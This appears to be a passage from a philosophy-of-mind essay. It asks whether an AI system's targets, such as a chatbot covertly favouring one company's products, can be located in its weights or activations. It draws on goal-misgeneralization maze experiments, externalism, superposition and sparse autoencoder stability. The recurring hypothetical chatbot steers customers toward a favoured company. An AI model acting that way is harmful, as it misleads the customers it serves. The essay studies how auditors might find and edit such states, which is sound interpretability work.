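Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum believe that experiments can answer some questions of this kind. If you have stored the belief that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, you should confirm the first more quickly because you have to infer the second. Response times might well separate stored beliefs from inferred ones here, but it's hard to see how they could pick out Cynthia's representation from a billion near-equivalents. Similarly, the chatbot's internal state might concern the company, its brand name, or anything that carries its logo. Unless the chatbot can encounter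 one of these without another, there may be no fact about which one the state represents.

### What a disposition needs underneath it

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's more basic objection is that dispositions don't explain how anything happens. When a ball breaks a window, the impact and the structure of the glass cause the break, and calling the glass fragile only indicates that it has such a structure. If beliefs are dispositions, then the basis of those dispositions must be what causes behaviour. A dispositionalist could say that the basis is neural, but the same belief might have a different neural basis in each person, which would make general laws about it hopeless. Or the basis might consist of mental representations, but then the dispositionalist seems to have become a representationalist.

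A chatbot's dispositions must have a basis, as a vase's fragility does. But each disposition need not have its own part of the system as its basis, since one atomic structure makes glass both fragile and transparent.

Suppose a chatbot gives a product 2 points if the favoured company makes it, subtracts 1 point if it is expensive, and recommends any product with a positive score. The company's cheap products score 2 and its expensive ones score 1, so the chatbot recommends both. Rivals' cheap products score 0 and their expensive ones −1, so it recommends neither. The two numbers together are the basis of the disposition to recommend the company's expensive products, but no separate part of the chatbot is dedicated to that disposition. The score for these products is always the sum of the score for the company's cheap products and the score for rivals' expensive ones (2 − 1 = 1), so nobody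 can change it without changing at least one of the other two.

In this chatbot, the favouritism as a whole depends on a single component, since setting the 2 to zero would remove it. Another chatbot could just store a score for every product in the catalogue, with scores that happen to match those of the first. It would make the same recommendations, but its favouritism would depend on a table with thousands of entries, none of which indicates who makes the product. Removing the favouritism would mean correcting the entries for all the company's products.

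The word "favouritism" does not refer to a mechanism that these two chatbots share, so Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could fairly say that it does not explain how either works. They make a similar point about personality traits. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps you predict that they have no credit card debt, but does not tell you what mechanism is responsible. A dispositionalist can accept this. An attribution may be good enough to predict what a system will do but be no use to someone who wants to edit it.

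### Does a liberal representationalism collapse?

Perhaps both sides can be right if "representation" is used loosely enough. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, argues that representationalists face a dilemma. They can say that a system represents that there is beer in the fridge whenever it has the dispositions of someone who believes it, in which case they are dispositionalists who use misleading language. Or they can make specific claims about how the system stores and retrieves its representations. The more specific these claims are, the more likely they are to be false, and the less they bear on why we care what anyone believes.

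The two chatbots suggest that there is room between these options. Saying that both represent the company just because both favour it would indeed add nothing. But we could require less than a stored sentence and more than the right behaviour: an internal state that depends on whether the company makes the product, that the system uses in scoring products of every kind, and that, if altered, would change how the system treats the company. The chatbot that awards 2 points has such a state. The state could be distributed, but the claim that a system has one is still substantive, because it is false of the chatbot with the table.

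Schwitzgebel considered a middle position of this kind in *Industrial Grade Realism About Beliefs* and expected it to inherit the drawbacks of both extremes. He is partly right. The claim could turn out to be empirically false, although researchers can test it in an artificial system by intervening. The state also need not have a content that matches any ordinary sentence, such as "this company makes the best laptops", so it would not give Fodor everything he wanted. That mismatch matters less for the question of targets, where we only need something that stands for the company.

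The dilemma is more effective against anyone who makes such a state part of the *definition* of favouring. They would have to say that the chatbot with the table does not favour the company at all, even though the company's rivals lose exactly as many sales because of it. Even a moderate representationalism therefore looks too demanding as a definition, though it may well be true as a hypothesis about how a particular system works.

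Both sides are closer to this view than one might expect. In *Dispositionalism vs Representationalism*, Schwitzgebel (2016) wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive scientists could one day point to a particular structure and show that it is what you have when you believe, for example, that your daughter is at school. In the 2019 discussion, Mandelbaum said he had little interest in defining belief and wanted to know whether cognitive science contains states similar enough to beliefs to explain why ordinary talk of beliefs works so well and why it sometimes fails. He also accepted the old-fashioned architecture that Schwitzgebel attributed to him, in which a specific representation is either present or absent and has its effects because of its content.

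### A network without separate beliefs

Trained networks give reason to doubt that architecture. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that common sense is committed to *propositional modularity*, the claim that beliefs and desires are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help cause behaviour and other attitudes. For example, Henry can forget that his car keys are in the refrigerator without forgetting anything else. Alice may have two reasons to go to her office, to send some emails and to talk to her research assistant. Common sense allows that only her wish to see her assistant caused her to go today, even though the emails would have been reason enough.

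Ramsey and colleagues then built a small network, Network A, that appears to have no such states. It takes a sentence such as "Dogs have fur", coded as sixteen ones and zeros, passes it through four hidden units, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. They trained it on sixteen sentences until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

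The information that dogs have fur is spread across much of Network A. The network has 73 numbers: 64 weights from the inputs to the hidden units, 4 weights from the hidden units to the output, and 5 biases, which are added to the units' totals. The code for "Dogs have fur" contains eight ones, and an input of zero contributes nothing, so the answer depends on 32 of the input weights and the 9 other numbers. Of these 41 numbers, 33 also help to produce the answer to "Cats have fur". Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". It differed from Network A in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the extra fact.

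They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether a particular belief was at work in such a network on a given occasion. They argued that if human memory works like this, nothing in us matches the common-sense notion of a belief, and beliefs will turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. They did not claim that human memory does work like this.

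One reply is that the facts may be separable in a way that is hard to see. A word processor can scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, but someone who knew the addresses could still erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden scheme like this would seriously undermine their argument, but thought it was up to their critics to find one. The targeted edits now possible in language models suggest that some contents are more separable there than in Network A, perhaps because Network A had to fit sixteen facts through four hidden units. A larger network has room to keep facts apart, although it may not.

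Other critics proposed that each belief is a pattern of activation. Each sentence produces a distinct pattern in the four hidden units, even though the weights overlap. Ramsey and colleagues objected that beliefs last. A person can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but an activation pattern disappears as soon as the network processes something else. The critics then suggested that the lasting belief is the disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues granted that such dispositions last, but denied that they are separate enough. For example, Inspector Clouseau may infer that the butler is lying from his belief that the village hotel is closed, or from his belief that the morning train no longer runs. If both beliefs are dispositions of the same weights, they argued, it is unclear what it would mean for one to be active and the other idle.

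This objection is convincing for Network A, which answers each question in one step, but less so for a system that reasons in stages. A language model could store the facts about the hotel and the train in overlapping weights, but produce activations that carry only the fact about the train while it works out that the butler is lying. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, likewise places standing attitudes in a network's weights and active ones in its activations. The active attitudes could be separate even if the standing attitudes overlapped.

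One can also deny that common sense is committed to propositional modularity. Egan's *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* defends a minimal reading of common-sense psychology that is compatible with even radical discoveries about how the mind works. Schwitzgebel's account has the same implication because it treats attitudes like personality traits, and the lack of an extraversion module would not show that there are no extraverts.

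But this reply has difficulty with Alice. She has the dispositions that go with both desires, so they don't reveal which desire took her to the office. Asking whether she would have gone without the wish to see her assistant doesn't help either, because the emails would have been reason enough. An auditor could face the same problem with a chatbot that recommends the favoured company's laptop to a customer for whom it is also the best choice. Whether favouritism produced *that* recommendation depends on what happened inside the chatbot during that run, even if having the attitude is only a matter of dispositions.

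### Beliefs and desires in AI systems

Although Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, he hesitates to attribute beliefs to language models because his version of the view includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. A system with no experiences would be an in-between case at best. He therefore introduces the term *belief\** for belief without any commitment to consciousness. A model has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France if, among other things, it consistently says so when asked and often relies on this in other contexts where it is relevant. One could define favouring\* in the same way, and establish it without looking inside the model. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) similarly concludes that our everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, as long as we understand these in undemanding terms.

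Chalmers wants researchers to look inside AI systems and identify both the propositions they represent and their attitudes to those propositions, an approach he calls *propositional interpretability*. He argues that finding the active concepts is not enough, because *kill* and *humans* could be active in a system that represents "kill humans" or in one that represents "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition is not enough either, since a system that represents that banks often deny loans to some group might believe this or have it as a goal. The most ambitious form of the approach would be a "thought log" that records a system's important attitudes as they change. To avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds, he allows for generalised attitudes that even a thermostat could have, when it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70.

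One can keep a thought log without assuming that every entry corresponds to a separate component of the system. Chalmers was inspired by Lewis, who asked how to work out a person's beliefs and desires from all the physical facts about him, and by Donald Davidson, who used only the facts about behaviour. In Lewis's version, an interpreter could use all the facts about a system's internals and still attribute an attitude to the system as a whole.

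Researchers who look for beliefs inside models end up needing dispositions as well. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to be right, cohere with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects, and guide what the model does, which a probe alone can't establish. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask for both robust internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet the main conditions in several theories of representation. They also find some evidence of dispositions to act, particularly from games, but consider the data inconclusive.

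Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that this kind of research starts in the wrong place. They point out that philosophers distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A defence lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent without believing it. An accepted claim can guide behaviour, cohere with other claims and apply across many subjects, so a state could meet most tests for a belief and still be an acceptance. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptances vary with what is at stake, so telling them apart requires changing the evidence and the stakes and observing what the system does. Friedman and Duede make a similar argument about desires, and suggest that even perfect access to a model's internals might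 be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether it has any.

They are right that inspecting a state in a single setting doesn't show what it is for, which is also why they want to use interpretability tools alongside behavioural tests. But behavioural tests sample only some of the situations that a disposition covers. The chatbot that awards 2 points to the company's products and the one with the table would get identical results on any test that used the current catalogue. If the company bought a rival, the first would start to favour the rival's products as soon as it registered the change of owner, while the second would not change until someone rewrote its table.

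## Can the surroundings settle what a behaviour is aimed at?

"It favours this company" and "it favours these particular products" describe both chatbots equally well until the favoured company buys a rival. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created the same kind of ambiguity in a real system by training an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. They then gave it mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. In mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

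The agent still found its way around, so the change had not simply confused it. But its training did not favour colour over shape, because every rewarded object had been both yellow and a line. Choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers wanted lines, and what they wanted is a fact outside the agent. So something outside a system may help determine what its behaviour is aimed at. If so, a search inside the system might never reveal the whole target.

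### Several targets for one training history

Langosco and colleagues treat finding an agent's objective as a problem of inference. If R is a candidate objective and τ is a path that the agent takes, then

P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

The probability of an objective given the path is proportional to the probability of the path given the objective, P(τ | R), times the objective's prior probability. In the training mazes, an agent that seeks yellow things and an agent that seeks lines would take the same paths. P(τ | R) is therefore the same for both, so no number of training runs would change the relative odds of the two objectives.

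Runs with the gem and the red line do change the odds between a yellow-seeker and a line-seeker. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment in smaller mazes, where an agent heading for one object accidentally stepped on another first about 20% of the time. So a yellow-seeker would reach the gem first in about 80% of runs, and a line-seeker in about 20%. Each run that ends at the gem multiplies the odds in favour of yellow by 4, and three such runs multiply them by 64.

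This calculation compares only the candidates we thought of. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents and arrived at another one. The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, one for each colour channel, and the objects in the simplified mazes had these values:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
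| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze with a black background might use only the green channel of the image. If it has to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it can't see the line, so it goes to the gem and seems to care about colour. If it has to choose between the gem and a green line, the line looks exactly like the yellow one from its training, so it goes to the line and seems to care about shape.

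Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a network's initial weights and its training mazes. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem. In a second set of 100, with black backgrounds, agents that preferred green lines to red ones also tended to prefer the gem to a red line, as the explanation predicts. The correlation accounted for 56% of the variation, so the choice of channel probably doesn't explain all of it. One agent preferred both lines to the gem, and the green line to the red, so it may have learned the shape.

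The green-channel agent seeks something like "a line that is bright in the green channel", so neither "yellow things" nor "lines" describes its target correctly. Nobody would have guessed this target from watching the agent train.

### How finely can we specify a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this difficulty affects every attribution of a goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry, and it might or might not still run if it could only eat the cheese later. In their general version, we have to say whether a system's goal consists of the propositions p₁ to pₙ or of those propositions plus pₙ₊₁. If twenty properties were present every time the mouse found cheese, over a million sets of those properties (2²⁰) might make up its goal.

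One remedy is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) discusses Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as that of catching a mouse. But if it would have pounced on a mouse, we have a reason to say that it was after mice. The gem and the red line provide a similar test of what the maze agent is after.

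This remedy can separate two possible targets only if the system is disposed to behave differently toward them. An agent that sees only the green channel is not disposed to treat yellow lines differently from green or white ones, so no maze could reveal which of these its behaviour is aimed at. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that we cannot measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system, although it may be useful in practice.

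Their examples don't support such a strong conclusion. There may be no fact about whether a mouse wants mozzarella in particular or cheese in general, but there can still be a fact about whether it wants the cheese or the way out. Even the green-channel agent's behaviour rules out most candidate targets. The unsettled details still matter for localisation, because a researcher who looks inside that agent for a state that stands for yellow lines will be looking for a category that the agent doesn't use.

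### The mouse and the yellow thing

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system. They imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They suggest that the mouse's goal is cheese, even though nothing in the mouse encodes cheese as such, because the environment helps to define the goal. They compare the mouse to an astronaut travelling to the Evening Star, whose destination is Venus whether or not she knows that the Evening Star is Venus.

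Suppose we put a bar of yellow soap in the maze and the mouse runs to it. If its goal is to find something yellow, it has succeeded. If its goal is cheese, it has made a mistake, just as the light-seeking cart would if it had a representation of the lamp and charged at a mirror. The mouse's brain could be in the same state in both cases. If its goal is cheese, that is because it learned to chase yellow things in a place where the yellow things were cheese.

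This is close to *content externalism*, the view that what a mental state is about can depend on things outside the body of whoever has it. The best-known argument for it comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its oceans and taps contain a different chemical, which looks and tastes like water and which people there call "water". If you and your exact duplicate on Twin Earth had both said "water is wet" in 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, you would have been talking about water and your duplicate about the other chemical, although there was no relevant difference between your brains.

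In *Individualism and the Mental*, Burge gives a second argument, based on other people's use of words rather than on chemistry. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge argues that if the man's body and history were the same, but the doctors around him used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh, his belief would be true and would be about a different condition.

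According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind*, Tim Crane rejects Burge's argument on the grounds that the man has the same dispositions in both situations and therefore the same concept, which covers the wider range of ailments. Other philosophers accept the arguments but think that duplicates also share a *narrow content*. Fodor proposed that this is a function from surroundings to ordinary contents. Your function would give *water* for Earth and the other substance for Twin Earth. Critics object that such a function isn't true or false of anything, so it is hardly a content at all.

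To predict behaviour, we need the part that duplicates share, whatever we call it. To predict that the mouse will run to the soap, we need to know that it responds to yellow and that the soap is yellow. The history of the cheese only helps us judge whether the mouse has made an error.

### What the state is about and where it is

The state is still in the head even if its surroundings help determine what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry treats Putnam's claim that meanings "just ain't in the head" as an overstatement, and borrows an example from Davidson to explain why. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical burn from a lamp is not a sunburn, but the sunburn is still on the skin. *Foundations of Mind*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's collected essays, likewise says that meanings are in the head, although external reality partly determines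 which meanings they are.

The same holds for a chatbot. Suppose that unrelated companies in two countries are both called Northstar, and that engineers in each country train a chatbot on text about their own Northstar. By coincidence, the texts are identical, word for word, and so are the resulting weights. If externalists are right, each chatbot favours a different company. But because their weights are the same, whatever carries the favouritism in one also carries it in the other, whether that is a single direction in the activations or a pattern over thousands of units. Externalism therefore can't settle whether the representation is localised or distributed.

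An auditor with only the weights could find the state and remove it, but could not tell which Northstar it concerned without finding out where the training text came from.

A more radical kind of externalism does put some representations outside the body. In an example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes facts in a notebook, including the address of a museum. Clark and Chalmers argue that the sentence about the museum is one of Otto's beliefs, because he relies on the notebook as other people rely on memory. Critics reply that the notebook only helps Otto think. The encyclopedia entry describes this view as logically independent of content externalism, and many philosophers accept one and reject the other.

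Even if Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto's belief about the museum is localised, since it takes up one line of one page. A chatbot that looked up "recommend Northstar" in a file of notes would be similar. Its favouritism would partly depend on something outside the network, and anyone could remove that favouritism by deleting those two words.

### Could the surroundings do the directing?

Some philosophers of biology think the surroundings do more than fix what a state is about. In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) argue that a system pursues a goal because it is inside a larger structure, a "field", that directs it. Sea turtles, for example, find the beach where they hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field. Wherever a turtle starts and however far it strays, the field can put it back on course. Babcock and McShea grant that the turtle's brain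 is crucial, but say that only the field directs the turtle. By this standard, a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl is also goal-directed, though only minimally.

The theory is right that the surroundings can contribute a lot to a behaviour, as they do for someone following Cummins's list of turns, but a field doesn't settle what the behaviour is aimed at. In the same light, Braitenberg's vehicle 2A drives away from the lamp and 2B speeds towards it, because their wiring differs. Dung beetles, one of Babcock and McShea's own examples, raise a similar difficulty. They use the Milky Way to roll their dung in a straight line, and lose their way if a shield blocks their view of the sky. They are trying to get away from the dung pile, where other beetles might rob them. The Milky Way guides them, but nothing about it makes leaving the pile their goal.

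An older tradition, which Tugby calls the system-property theory, holds that goal-directedness depends on a system's current organisation, not on its history or its designers' intentions. A system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome from different starting points and compensates for disturbances along the way. If a weapon were organised to kill innocent people, that would be its goal, even if its makers had built it for another purpose. On this theory, the maze agent's target is whatever it would persistently seek, and it doesn't matter that its designers wanted it to seek lines.

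The two approaches suit different purposes. We can say that the agent has gone wrong only if we know what its designers wanted. But someone sharing a maze with it would do better to know how the agent is organised and what is in the maze.

### Can we read a goal from the weights?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals need not be intrinsic properties of agents. They support this with an experiment as well as with the mouse. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved sorting points into two groups, but the points came from different distributions. They then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear classifiers did better than chance. They acknowledge that the classifiers may have been unsuited to the job, but suspect the deeper reason is that networks do not directly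 encode goals. The same goal can correspond to many different sets of weights.

A network's weights determine everything it does with a given input. If the two tasks called for different answers to the same points, and each network had learned its task, then each network's weights must have contained information about which task it had learned. Anyone could have identified the task by running the network on a few points and looking at the answers.

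A small example shows how the information could be present but hard to read. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*. One task requires the output to have the same sign as the input, and the other requires the opposite sign. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) solve the first task, while (2, −3) and (−2, 3) solve the second. You can't identify the task from *a* or *b* alone. No weighted sum of the two separates the pairs by task, but the sign of their product does.

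A non-linear classifier could learn to multiply two numbers. But a network with 100 hidden units instead of one would have 200 weights and 19,900 pairs of weights, and only 100 of those pairs matter. A classifier trained on 1,000 examples might easily fail to find them. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had hidden layers, this could explain their result without externalism.

Another possibility is more favourable to them. Suppose one task is to separate numbers near 0 from numbers near 10, and the other is to separate numbers near 2 from numbers near 8. A network that draws the line at 5 solves both. Its weights would then not show which task it had trained on, and only its history could. One could check whether this happened by testing each network on the task it had *not* trained on. High scores would mean that the weights were neutral between the two tasks, and low scores would mean that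 the classifiers had missed something. Even if the weights were neutral, it is doubtful that a network that sorts points has a goal in the sense that a mouse does.

Activations are often a better place than weights to look for a representation of a target. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move step by step through a grid towards a goal square. Probes on its activations recovered a rough map of the grid, including the goal's approximate position, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. The prompt showed the model the whole grid, so the goal's position had to enter the network somewhere, and a probe alone can't prove that the model used it. Still, the result shows that a target can be readable from activations even when looking for it in the weights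 would be hopeless, because the same weights are used for every grid.

The timing of the probe also matters. The model's activations preserved more of the layout and of its longer plans before it reasoned about its next move than afterwards, when they had shifted towards that move. A researcher who probed only afterwards might conclude that the model represented its next move but hardly represented its destination.

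## How can a target be represented without being in one place?

A probe can recover a goal's position from a network's activations whether one unit encodes it or thousands encode it together. Neuroscientists have long argued over the same two possibilities in the brain. A *localist* code dedicates a cell or group of cells to one thing, while a *distributed* code uses the same cells to represent different things.

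### Grandmother cells and rats in mazes

The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story that the cognitive scientist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon discovers "mother cells", which respond only to the patient's mother, whether she appears in person, in a photograph or in a caricature. The surgeon removes several thousand of them from Portnoy, the hero of a Philip Roth novel, which cures his obsession with his mother. The surgeon then goes on to study grandmother cells. The term came to mean a neuron that stands for one person, and textbooks mostly mentioned the idea to dismiss it.

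Portnoy's code is localist even though it uses thousands of cells, because the surgeon can remove them all without affecting what Portnoy knows about anyone else.

In 2005, researchers at UCLA and Caltech recorded from single neurons in epilepsy patients and found one that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name. They took this as evidence of a *sparse* code, in which a small share of the cells responds to any one person. They did not conclude that it was the only neuron that responded to her, or that it would respond to no one else. If only one neuron in a billion had responded to her, their electrodes would almost certainly have missed it.

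The classic evidence for distributed codes comes from Karl Lashley, who trained rats to run mazes for food and cut out parts of their cortex before or after the training. How badly a rat did depended on how much cortex he removed, but not on where. Lashley concluded that memories are spread widely across the cortex. His result does not quite prove this, since a rat can find its way by sight, smell or touch, and might have a separate localised memory for each. The pattern also does not hold for every brain function, since small injuries to certain areas can severely impair a person's speech.

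### One pattern over four neurons

A small example shows how a code can behave like Lashley's rats. Suppose a network represents a lamp by setting four neurons to (½, ½, ½, ½). A later stage detects the lamp by multiplying each activation by ½ and adding the results, which gives 4 × (½ × ½) = 1. Deleting any one neuron lowers the reading to 0.75, and deleting any two lowers it to 0.5.

Suppose the network approaches the lamp whenever the reading is above 0.7. A researcher who deleted the neurons one at a time would see no change in the network's behaviour, and might wrongly conclude that none of them helped represent lamps.

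Now describe the same activations using different axes:

- (½, ½, ½, ½)
- (½, ½, −½, −½)
- (½, −½, ½, −½)
- (½, −½, −½, ½)

Each axis has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so this is just a rotation. On the new axes the lamp's code is (1, 0, 0, 0). Deleting the first coordinate takes the reading from 1 to 0, and deleting any of the others leaves it at 1. The lamp's code is now all in one coordinate, although the network has not changed.

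The new axes also separate the lamp from other things. Suppose the network represents a door as (½, ½, −½, −½), using the same four neurons as the lamp. If only the lamp is present and we delete the first neuron, the lamp reading falls to 0.75 and the door reading changes from 0 to −0.25. If we delete the lamp's coordinate instead, the lamp reading falls to 0 and the door reading doesn't change.

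Where the lamp is represented depends on which parts we count. Brain injuries destroy cells, so a surgeon has good reason to count cells. In a transformer's residual stream, no operation favours individual units, and a researcher can delete a direction as easily as a unit. A representation of the lamp along a single direction is therefore fully localised there, even if that direction spans many units.

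### More features than dimensions

Four neurons allow only four patterns at right angles to one another. A language model has a few thousand dimensions at each token and seems to need many more concepts than that. The *superposition hypothesis*, as Barez and colleagues state it, is that networks represent far more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles.

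The simplest case has three features in two dimensions. We can place them 120 degrees apart:

lamp = (1, 0), door = (−½, √3/2), wall = (−½, −√3/2).

The dot product of any two of the vectors is −½. For the lamp and the door, it is 1 × (−½) + 0 × √3/2 = −½. This overlap is called *interference*, and its effect depends on how many features are active at once.

| Features present | Activations | Lamp reading | Door reading | Wall reading |
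|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| Lamp and door | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Lamp, door and wall | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If only the lamp is present, the interference is harmless because the network can replace negative numbers with zero. If the lamp and the door are both present, each reads at half strength. If all three features are present, they cancel out and all read as zero. The arrangement is therefore useful only when the features are rarely active together. If each feature independently appears in 1% of inputs, two or more will appear together in about 0.03%.

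Superposition also means that removing one target can affect another, even when the first is represented in one place. The lamp has a single direction here, the horizontal axis. If we delete the horizontal coordinate while a door is in view, the door's activations become (0, √3/2), and its reading falls from 1 to ¾.

Interference between any two features is much smaller in a large network. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64 in size. But interference from many features adds up. If 100 other features are active, their combined interference with a given reading is typically about 10/64, or 0.16.

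Small networks learn arrangements of this kind. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), features in trained toy networks formed shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra, and the networks represented more features when each was active less often. The paper cautions that these shapes seem too elegant to be true and are probably partly a quirk of the toy model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, adds that the arrangement depends on the training objective and the data, and that correlated features can form clusters and cycles.

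Some overlap may be useful. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes a hypothetical game-playing model that represents rock, paper and scissors as a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails along a separate axis. A method that returned five separate directions would not show that three of them belong together.

Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Researchers often cite neurons that respond to several unrelated things as evidence for it, but Barez and colleagues point out that such neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give every feature its own. In the four-neuron example, the lamp and the door share every neuron even though there are enough neurons to represent them separately.

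### How sparse autoencoders look for features

If features are directions, how can anyone find them without knowing in advance what to look for? The most popular method is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector **h** into a long list of numbers **z**, most of them zero, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild **h** from that list:

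**z** = σ(W₁**h** + **b**₁), **ĥ** = W₂**z** + **b**₂.

Here σ is a function that removes negative numbers, and each column of W₂ is one direction in the larger network's activation space. The autoencoder often has tens of thousands of these directions, which are its *features*. In the standard version, training minimises

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …).

The squared term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The other term penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Another version, TopK, drops this second penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers in **z**.

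The triangle shows why sparsity helps. An autoencoder that has learned the directions for lamp, door and wall can rebuild a door's activations, (−½, √3/2), with one feature at strength 1. An autoencoder that has learned only left, right, up and down would need left at strength 0.5 and up at about 0.87, a total of about 1.37. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the one that uses the door's own direction.

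Researchers then work out what each feature stands for, usually by collecting the passages that activate it most. Many now have a language model propose a description and test whether the description predicts when the feature activates on new text.

Some early results looked like grandmother cells. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI reported a neuron in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active on pictures of the bridge and mentions of it in several languages. Some researchers hoped that larger autoencoders would eventually list every feature in a model, so that someone could check the list for anything dangerous.

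That hope requires the features to form a unique and complete set of units that do not break down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls such units *canonical*.

### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

The features a sparse autoencoder finds depend heavily on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in those weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had a counterpart in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine autoencoders for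 Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had clear meanings. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had no real counterpart in the other run. An auditor who trains only one autoencoder could therefore miss a feature for a particular company that would have appeared with a different random start.

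The share of stable features depends heavily on how many features each input can use. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK autoencoders on a tiny model at each of three limits. About 64% of features appeared in all three runs when the limit was 64 features per input, and 56% when it was 128. At 256 the figure was around 3%, partly because most features in those autoencoders hardly ever fired. They also found that features with close neighbours in the same autoencoder were more likely to reappear than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected.

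Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of features turned up in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Hiding the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than hiding four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to be rarer and to respond to superficial things such as word fragments.

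The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. In the triangle example, suppose one autoencoder learns directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction in one set is 60 degrees from the nearest in the other, a cosine similarity of ½, so none of the features match. Yet both sets span the same plane, and either can rebuild any vector in it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

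A target represented in such a region would have a reproducible location, but that location would be the region as a whole. The autoencoder's directions within the region would depend on chance details of its training.

### Missing features and manufactured ones

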